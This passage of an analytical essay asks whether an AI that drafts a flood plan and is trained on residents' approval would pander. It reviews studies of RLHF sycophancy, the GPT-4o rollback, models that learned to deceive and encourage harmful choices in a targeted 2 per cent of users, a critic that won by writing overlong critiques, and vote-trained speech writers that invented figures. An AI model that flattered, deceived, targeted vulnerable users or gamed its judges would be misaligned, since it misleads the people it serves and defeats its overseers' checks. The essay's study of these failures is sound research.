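Debate did better in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When people instead talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A drafter that explains its own plan is more like the single adviser than the debate.

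Debate helped, but human judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote, which was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve the results.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if 1,001 residents voted independently and each was right 57.6 per cent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. But 57.6 per cent is an average over many questions, and on some of them most people may have been wrong. A city's residents would also read the same debate, so a misleading argument could fool many of them at once.

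Using AI judges instead of residents isn't a safe alternative. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. This drop may have been due to chance.

A critic can also learn to win without being right. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. With the critic in place, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without it. But in early trials with no word limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques, which the judge tended to accept, and it won nearly every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they admit that a critic sometimes needs more room to explain a real flaw. A critic trained on residents' votes might learn to frighten them about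 a sound embankment.

Critics and debates can help most with definitions and length, because the relevant facts are in the plan and only need to be found. They can't reveal the size of a charge that the flood office hasn't set, and they can't separate the park from the car-park contract. The city could require a separate vote on each part of a bundle, much as many US states limit a bill to a single subject. This would also break up some packages that only work together, such as an embankment and the pumps that drain the land behind it.

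The city could also cap a plan's length at, say, 20 pages. But the drafter could meet the cap by leaving the details to later regulations. The city would then have to send residents those regulations to review too, and residents would soon be reading hundreds of pages again.

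## Is a drafter that seeks approval like a sycophantic chatbot?

A drafter can win approval for a poor plan without hiding anything, by basing the plan on a popular mistake. Suppose many residents wrongly believe that dredging the river would keep their streets dry. A plan built around dredging might well please them more than one that explained why dredging won't work. Chatbots do something similar when they tell users that a mistaken belief is right, and researchers know a fair amount about how this behavior arises.

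### How training produces agreement

If raters choose agreeable answers a little too often, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. RLHF can then turn the raters' slight preference into a strong tendency for the chatbot to agree.

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

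The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

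More optimisation didn't always produce more sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy fell when Sharma and colleagues used that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, and some forms rose during reinforcement learning. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why RLHF can either increase or reduce sycophancy. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If every agreeing answer scores 1.2 and every correction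 scores 1.0, the share of agreeing answers rises to 34 per cent when β is 1 and to 76 per cent when β is 10. If the scores were swapped, the share would fall to about 5 per cent when β is 10.

Under light pressure, training amplifies agreement with false beliefs mainly when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy pressure, the highest scores matter more, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can outweigh a better average for corrections. Training would have nothing to amplify in a model that never agreed with false beliefs to begin with.

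The gap in scores comes from raters, and it depends on how lopsided their preferences are as well as how often agreement wins. Suppose there are ten equally common corrections. An agreeing answer beats nine of them 60 per cent of the time, but loses 99 per cent of the time to the tenth, which explains the error unusually well. Agreement wins about 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet the reward model will score corrections higher on average. This is because its scores are based on the logarithm of the odds, which averages −0.09 for the agreeing answer. The result is mildly encouraging for the flood plan, since a very good explanation of why dredging fails could have a large effect on the scores.

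Shapira and colleagues checked the condition on public reward models, using factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion. Answers that agreed with the suggestion scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of N answers, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This test is useful because the theorems assume unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

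They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tested it in training, and it relies on knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models that preferred a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, even on questions where the same model picked the right answer if the user made no suggestion. They tried a cruder fix, deleting the signal for agreement from the models' internal activity, but couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A city that marked down popular plans would likewise penalise some good ones, because residents are often right.

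### Are the raters to blame?

People's taste for agreement may be weaker than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three large collections of human comparisons. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

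| Who compared the answers | Net preference for agreement, all claims (points) | Where the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Members of the public (Chatbot Arena) | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was also for agreeing with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people teach models to flatter them.

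That seems fair for the averages, but the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena are hard to dismiss. Voters there choose whichever answer they personally like, which is closer to what residents do at citizen review than the other two tasks. The study also didn't train any models on these comparisons. A weak average preference is compatible with the findings of Shapira and colleagues, which require agreement to score higher only on some questions.

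AI judges can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write marking schemes for them. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on these schemes agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for one trained on schemes that stressed the opposite values. The difference is modest, but a city that had an AI judge score drafts for "community harmony" could introduce this bias without noticing.

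A model can become more sycophantic even when nobody's preferences favour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, dropped a correct answer after a user challenged it. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during a stage of training on pairs of answers, one labelled better and the other worse. Yet the answers labelled better agreed with users slightly less often than those labelled worse. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was labelled better only 10.6 per cent of the time.

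The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the better answer and a small one the worse, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way to a user. OLMo apparently picked up this difference from answers that had nothing to do with giving way. When the researchers trained it on those pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from the full data made little difference. No people rated these pairs, so the study gives little evidence about human raters, and it covers only fairly small models.

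A city could buy a general-purpose model, never train it on citizens' votes, and still get a drafter that gives in too easily to objections. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before developers trained the models as assistants, and present in every version afterwards. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models dropped high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

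If residents reject a plan because they want the wall a metre lower, a drafter with this habit might lower it in the next version, even if it has strong flood data supporting the original height. This is only an inference from short conversations about facts, and a drafter that redoes the engineering for each version may behave better.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

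The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

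The user trial was unlikely to catch this because it also measured approval. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns like those its testers raised, even when user trials look good. These accounts are OpenAI's own, and the company calls its diagnosis early, so the thumbs signal may have mattered more or less than it thought.

### Flattering only the people it works on

Users noticed the GPT-4o update partly because it flattered so many of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can produce behaviour that is much harder to notice. The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model acted as a therapist to users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of these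 users rated honest advice highly, but 2 per cent gave good ratings to a therapist who encouraged them.

The model learned to use background details to recognise the gullible 2 per cent of users, even when their gullibility wasn't stated outright. It encouraged these users and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

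Two remedies also worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one scenario, the model being trained had learned to lie that a failed ticket booking had succeeded. Removing the harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking at all.

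Williams and colleagues simulated all of these users and chose scenarios where they expected trouble. The results are good evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often it would.

### Politicians who know better

Political economists use the term "pandering" for a similar behaviour, in which an official chooses the policy that voters currently favour despite having reason to think another is better for them. The two classic models are in *Leadership and Pandering* by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) and *The Politician and the Judge* by Maskin and Tirole (2004). Both assume that the official knows more than voters do about which policy will work, and in both, even an official who wants the best for voters may pander to stay in office.

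A simplified version of Maskin and Tirole's model shows how. A mayor must choose between a river wall and a reservoir upstream. Residents think there is a 60 per cent chance that the wall is better, but the mayor's engineers have told her, correctly, that the reservoir is better. Residents can't see this advice, and they aren't sure that she wants what is best for them. They know that 70 per cent of mayors do, while the other 30 per cent want the opposite, perhaps because they have friends in the construction business.

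If every mayor did what she wanted, 78 per cent of those who chose the wall would be on the residents' side, compared with 61 per cent of those who chose the reservoir. A new mayor would have a 70 per cent chance of being on their side. Residents therefore have good reason to keep a mayor who builds the wall and replace one who builds the reservoir.

Suppose this mayor is on the residents' side. She values making the right choice at 1 and being in office at 0.5 a term, and she counts next term at 90 per cent of its value. She gets the 0.5 for her current term whatever she builds. If she builds the reservoir, she gets 1 for making the right choice but loses the election. If she builds the wall, she gets nothing for the choice but wins a second and final term, in which she can do the right thing, worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.35. So she builds the wall. A mayor with the opposite aims would build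 it too, so residents can no longer tell from the choice whether a mayor is on their side.

In these models, pandering should also disappear under some conditions. If the mayor cared nothing for office itself, the second term would be worth 0.9, and she would build the reservoir. She would also build it if residents were likely enough to find out in time that it was better. A chance of about 13 per cent is sufficient if they judge her by the result when they learn it and by whether she made the popular choice when they don't. In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, a leader who is far ahead of or far behind the challenger has no reason to pander, because one decision won't change the election result.

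A drafter trained only on approval is like a mayor who gets nothing from being right, so the first condition fails. The second also fails, because residents vote on day thirty and may wait decades for a serious flood. Maskin and Tirole suggest leaving technical decisions with slow feedback to officials who don't face re-election, such as judges, though the public then can't vote out bad officials.

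The drafter has one advantage over this mayor, who can't prove what her engineers told her. If the city publishes the survey and lets outsiders check it, residents can change their minds about the reservoir, and the drafter has less need to pander.

### One user or a whole electorate

A sycophantic chatbot can agree with everyone because each person gets a separate answer. A flood plan has to be the same for all residents, even if they believe opposite things. A drafter that seeks approval is therefore safer than the chatbot when few residents hold a mistaken belief, but more dangerous when many do.

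Suppose 30 per cent of residents wrongly believe that dredging works, and that residents will vote against any plan that contradicts their view. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with each resident, so it would mislead only the 30 per cent. A drafter seeking approval would leave dredging out, because including it would lose 70 per cent of the vote. If 60 per cent believed in dredging, the drafter would put it in the plan, and all residents would pay for it, including the 40 per cent who knew it wouldn't work.

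Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. The city would lose this protection if it let the drafter write a personal summary for each resident, or answer residents' questions through a chatbot that knew who they were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in the worst case. A chatbot with such profiles could tell residents who believe in dredging that the plan includes some, while assuring everyone else that it includes little. Even if only 2 per cent of voters were susceptible, they could decide a close vote.

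Residents may also be worse judges than paid raters in one respect, because at citizen review they would be judging how well a plan fits their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is greatest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to reward an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this.

### A rating or a veto

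A veto is probably safer than a rating, because under a veto a plan only has to pass. Suppose a plan needs half the vote, and the drafter predicts the vote with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An honest plan with 62 per cent predicted support will pass about 99 times in 100. Flattery that raised its support to 85 per cent would add 23 points to a rating, but less than one percentage point to the plan's chance of passing.

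In a close vote, however, flattery can greatly improve a plan's chance of passing. An honest plan with 48 per cent predicted support has about a 34 per cent chance, and a flattering version with 56 per cent has about an 88 per cent chance. As with the politicians, the incentive to flatter is strongest when the result is in doubt. The city would lose the benefit of a veto altogether if it trained the drafter on the size of the majority instead of on whether plans passed.

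### Many quick judgments or a few slow ones

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went wrong. A handful of votes a year gives a drafter little chance to learn flattery, and residents have time to talk to their neighbours or an engineer before they decide. In these respects the drafter looks safer than a chatbot, unless the city trains it on quick surveys or simulated residents, which are much more like thumbs ratings.

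But slow judgments are more dangerous once something has gone wrong. OpenAI found its mistake within days and could restore the old model. Residents may not discover that dredging didn't work until years after the contractors have been paid.

### Private answers or a public text

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and if that reader already holds a mistaken belief, they would struggle to notice that the chatbot was agreeing just to please them. A flood plan can have thousands of readers, including hydrologists, journalists and the people who would lose money. If the drafter claimed outright that dredging would stop the floods, there is a good chance that someone would expose the claim as false before the vote.

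Scrutiny may work less well against subtler flattery. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, the model learned another way to avoid bad ratings. A drafter could likewise include a small dredging budget without claiming it would help. That would please people who believe in dredging and give critics no false claim to point to.

Opponents may also exploit a popular mistake instead of correcting it. If an honest plan leaves out dredging, a rival can campaign on the public's mistaken belief in it and ask why the city refuses to clean its own river. A drafter that had learned to predict such campaigns would have a reason to put the dredging back in.

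## What happened when AI systems were trained to win votes or endorsement?

Chatbots become sycophantic as a side effect of training on ratings. Researchers have also trained AI systems explicitly to win votes or endorsement, in experiments on sharing money, finding a group's common ground and writing campaign speeches. Each system had to solve part of the problem of drafting a law for citizens to accept or reject, though none drafted such a law.

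### A popular way to share money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. The rule governed an investment game that groups of four played for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and the rule then divided it among the players.

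Equal division gives players a reason to contribute nothing, because someone who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back, and the other 1.2 goes to the rest of the group. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the richest player puts in 4 of his 10 coins, and each of the other three puts in both of theirs. The fund grows from 10 to 16, and the rules divide it as follows.

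| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player gets back less than half of what he put in. He has little reason to be generous next time, and the fund depends heavily on him.

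Because training an AI on live players would have taken far too long, Koster and colleagues used games from roughly 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks as simulated players that imitated how people contribute. In pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on the same basis. If one rule paid a player a full round's coins more than its rival over ten rounds, she voted for it about 80 per cent of the time.

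The AI then adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. The resulting rule was similar, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

Koster and colleagues tested this rule on 2,508 new players. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a standard one, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one.

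The AI also beat human referees, who divided the fund themselves and earned £2 for each vote they won. It received 62.4 per cent of the votes according to the published paper, and 63.3 per cent according to an earlier version, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). The referees had played the game before but had practised refereeing on only three full games, whereas the AI had practised on about five million. Koster and colleagues still consider them strong opponents, because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing.

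### Simulated votes and real ones

The AI's rule did better in some groups than in others. The preprint breaks down the vote between it and the liberal egalitarian rule by how many coins the three other players received.

| Coins for each of the other three players | Simulated vote for the AI's rule | Real vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
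| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted that the AI's rule would win narrowly everywhere, but it lost in the most unequal groups and won easily in the equal ones. Some of the variation is probably chance. When Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal settings, the AI's share was 47.4 per cent, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from an even split. Still, an error of 8 or 13 points is large for a simulation based on thousands of people playing the same simple game. A city that simulated a vote on an embankment would have much less relevant data.

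Koster and colleagues also trained a rival AI on simulated players who tried to earn as much as they could. These players voted by the same formula as the imitations of real people, so the rival learned from realistic voting but less realistic contributions.

When the players' coins were unequal, the rival AI learned to neglect the richest player and pay mainly the other three. Real players in the richest position soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and hurt the other three players, whose votes the strategy had seemed likely to win easily. Of the 736 people who played under both AI-designed rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the original AI's rules. The two sets of rules did about equally well when everyone had the same number of coins.

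A drafter could make the same mistake with the flood plan. Suppose it proposes funding the embankment with a heavy levy on the city's three riverside hotels. Few residents own a hotel, so the plan does well in a simulated vote. If the hotels then close, the levy raises nothing and everyone else has to pay. Unlike the players in the game, who discovered this kind of problem before they voted, residents would discover it afterwards.

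### Ten rounds before the vote

Those ten rounds under each rule are probably the most important feature of the experiment. By the time they voted, the players had seen how much they earned under each rule and whether their group kept contributing. They also had money at stake, because a rule's chance of governing the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. In a questionnaire, the belief that a rule would make them better off was by far the best predictor of how they had voted. Their approval was therefore much closer to hindsight evaluation than to judging a forecast.

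The AI also couldn't persuade players with words and could win votes only by changing what they received. Players knew the two rules only as "referee A" and "referee B" and had to learn from experience how each one worked. The car-park deal, with its three good years and twelve bad ones, would have been impossible because the AI had to divide exactly what was in the fund and couldn't borrow from later rounds.

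Besides the vote, Koster and colleagues measured each group's total earnings and how equal the players were at the end. They found that the AI's rule balanced the two well, and that total earnings were higher than under the rival AI's rule. At least in that comparison, the more popular rule also seems to have benefited players more.

They leave open whether people would have voted differently after reading a description of each rule instead of playing under it. They also warn that an AI trained to win majorities could sacrifice a minority, such as the forty households that lose out under the flood plan, and say that their results don't support handing policy decisions to an AI.

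### Statements for people who disagree

People who vote on written proposals usually lack that kind of experience. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to write statements for such people that a group with different opinions will endorse. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

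The participants were 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then wrote many candidate statements for the group, and a second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The machine used these predicted rankings as votes to choose which statements the group would see.

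The participants ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine then produced revised versions, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes the high endorsement mainly to the simulated election. A large general-purpose model was worse at predicting people's rankings than a much smaller one trained on real rankings, so a city would probably have to collect data from its own residents.

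The 2024 study compared the machine with human mediators, one member from each of 75 groups. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus each time their group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two summarised the group's opinions.

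The machine did modestly better than amateurs. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since it produces a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

### What the criticism added

People preferred the revised statements to the originals in about two-thirds of cases. They may have done so only because they had put work into the revisions. Tessler and colleagues tested this by having other groups write criticisms and then compare two statements, only one of which took the criticisms into account. The groups still preferred the statement that reflected their criticisms.

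The criticism also helped minorities. On questions that divided a group, the smaller side made up 29 per cent of members on average. An analysis of the text found that its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of members, and 0.36 in the revised ones. A citizen veto provides no such criticism, because residents who reject the flood plan can't tell the drafter what they would change. The drafter has to guess why the plan lost.

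Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. Majorities gained support somewhat more often than minorities, but the researchers found no sign that the machine's statements had pushed people towards the side those statements favoured.

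Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions, and the main results held up. Some opinions shifted considerably; the share who wanted fewer people in prison, for instance, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. This assembly seems to be the closest any of these systems has come to field use.

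Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one didn't, and the machine doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If four members of a group believe that dredging will stop the floods, the machine will probably write a clear, well-balanced paragraph in favour of dredging, and the group will probably endorse it. The experiments measured endorsement, agreement and writing quality, but not whether anyone would be better off if a government followed the statements.

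### When a thousand people have to agree

The machine's statements were informative in groups of five, but in 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements" with little substance.

A small election shows how this could happen. Suppose two residents want a river wall, two want a reservoir, and one is undecided. The candidate statements are "build the wall", "build the reservoir" and "protect people's homes at a fair price". Supporters of each project rank the vague statement second and the other project last, and the undecided resident ranks the vague statement first. It beats each of the others by three votes to two, although it is only one person's favourite and doesn't say what to build. The machine's voting method always chooses a candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, so it would choose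 the vague statement here.

In small groups, criticism may prevent this, because someone can ask what the statement means in practice. The pressure towards blandness grows with group size. Suppose any specific promise puts off one person in twenty. In a group of five, it has a 77 per cent chance of putting off nobody. In a group of 1,000, it will put off about 50 people, and a system that optimises for broad endorsement has a reason to remove the promise unless it wins over others.

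A flood plan can't be quite so vague, since engineers have to build something. But a drafter could still be vague about whatever divides residents. For example, it could leave the flood office to set the charge later, which, like a bland statement, would avoid the question of who will pay.

Tessler and colleagues treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, meaning how people can supervise an AI system when they can't fully check its work. A member of a group of five could, in principle, read the other four opinions and judge whether the statement reflects them, but nobody can easily do that with 1,000 opinions. The machine might also include opinions that nobody expressed. As checking gets harder, training is more likely to reward statements that only look like common ground.

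They suggest AI critics, debate and splitting up the task as possible remedies. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each agreeing on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at each level to see where an opinion had disappeared.

Splitting the task could also distort the outcome. If every level followed its majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 out of 1,000 residents (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters). This is a worst case, because the Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow majorities, but nobody seems to have tested the layered version.

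The simulated election also depends on predicting everyone's rankings equally well. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Even a fair count could then misrepresent those people, because it would include votes they wouldn't have cast. The researchers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

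### Campaign speeches for simulated voters

Democratic AI and the Habermas Machine both learned from data on real people's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an AI model as the audience instead. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, social media posts and campaign speeches.

For each speech, a model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and was told to write one compelling paragraph that stayed faithful to it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters, who chose between two speeches. The voters were characters from an existing collection. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so this wasn't a representative electorate.

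El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two speeches for the same candidate, and training makes it more likely to write speeches like the one most voters preferred. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the voters thought of both speeches. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new candidates, and had GPT-4o look for problems in the speeches.

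| Model and training | Votes gained over an even split (points) | Speeches with disinformation, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

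Every version won more votes and showed more of both problems. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, which makes the trade-off hard to judge. The vote gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, and the rise in disinformation came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. That version of Qwen gained 2.4 points, beating the original by 52.4 to 47.6 per cent. The 22.3 per cent rise is relative, and amounts to about 13 more speeches with disinformation in every thousand.

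GPT-4o counted a speech as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that didn't appear in the model's instructions or the biography. "Disinformation" is a strong word for this, because a correct calculation of how long a candidate had been in office might count, as a made-up crime statistic would. An invented endorsement from a famous general would not count. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 18.

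### How a small preference for invented numbers could grow

The simulated voters read the speeches but not the biographies, so they couldn't tell which numbers the models had made up. An invented figure could help a speech but couldn't hurt it unless it sounded absurd. The models were instructed to be faithful, but the votes didn't reward them for it.

A fairly weak preference for speeches with invented numbers would be enough to explain the result. Suppose 5.7 per cent of a model's speeches contain an invented number, and such a speech beats one without 62 per cent of the time. If the model writes pairs of speeches and learns to imitate the winners exactly, the share rises to 7.0 per cent. With the same preference, ten repetitions would take it to about 35 per cent. El and Zou trained each model only once, so the ten-round figure is calculated rather than observed, and voters might well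 tire of statistics long before the share got that high. Still, the calculation suggests that a small rise in one round of training isn't necessarily reassuring.

The rise in disinformation may also depend on who the voters are. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained slightly more votes than before, but disinformation did not increase on average. Populist language, such as claims that "the system is broken", increased with both kinds of voter, so that result looks more reliable. In the social media task, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training with either method.

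El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen speeches, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the voters preferred.

Only the sales task involved real people. El and Zou showed product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2 per cent of their choices. The simulated customers had preferred it by almost exactly the same margin. This is decent evidence that an AI audience can predict people's taste in advertising, but it doesn't show that real voters reward invented numbers. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. For example, a longtime riverside resident might notice if a policy draft cited a flood that never happened.

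A city might find it harder than El and Zou did to train such a drafter. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its political content, though anyone can train an open model without asking permission.

### What the voters had to go on

The most encouraging of these results comes from the experiment in which voters knew most about what they were voting for.

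| | What the AI could change | What voters had to go on | Evidence besides approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic AI | How much each player received | Ten rounds under each rule | Total earnings and equality |
| Habermas Machine | The content and wording of a statement | The statement and their own opinions | Outside ratings of the writing |
| Moloch's Bargain | The content and wording of a speech | Two speeches | Counts of invented numbers and populist language |

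Experience may not explain why the results differed, because the experiments also differ in whether the voters were real, whether money was at stake and what kind of AI the researchers trained. Voters in the investment game could judge a rule by their own earnings, but it is harder to tell whether a statement on the voting age is right. The researchers also looked for harm in the experiment where it was clearest, whereas nobody counted invented claims in the Habermas Machine's statements.

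A drafter of the flood plan would have more freedom than any of these systems, because it could change both what residents receive, as Democratic AI did, and what they read about it. Residents would vote with little more information than the simulated voters had, apart from what they already know about their river.

No independent team seems to have repeated any of these experiments with human voters, and none seems to have combined a real policy choice with a written case for it. The investment game would suit such a test. Researchers could train one AI both to design a rule and to describe it, then have some groups vote after reading the description and others after playing ten rounds. All groups would then play under the winning rule. If the groups that had only read the description earned less, the difference would directly measure how much players lost because the AI's description had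 won their votes.

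## Does it help to use approval as a test and not as a training goal?

The AI systems in those experiments all learned from the votes or rankings they were meant to win. A city could instead build its drafting system for another purpose, such as minimising the flood damage engineers predict, and ask residents about a plan only once it is finished.

### Three uses of the same vote

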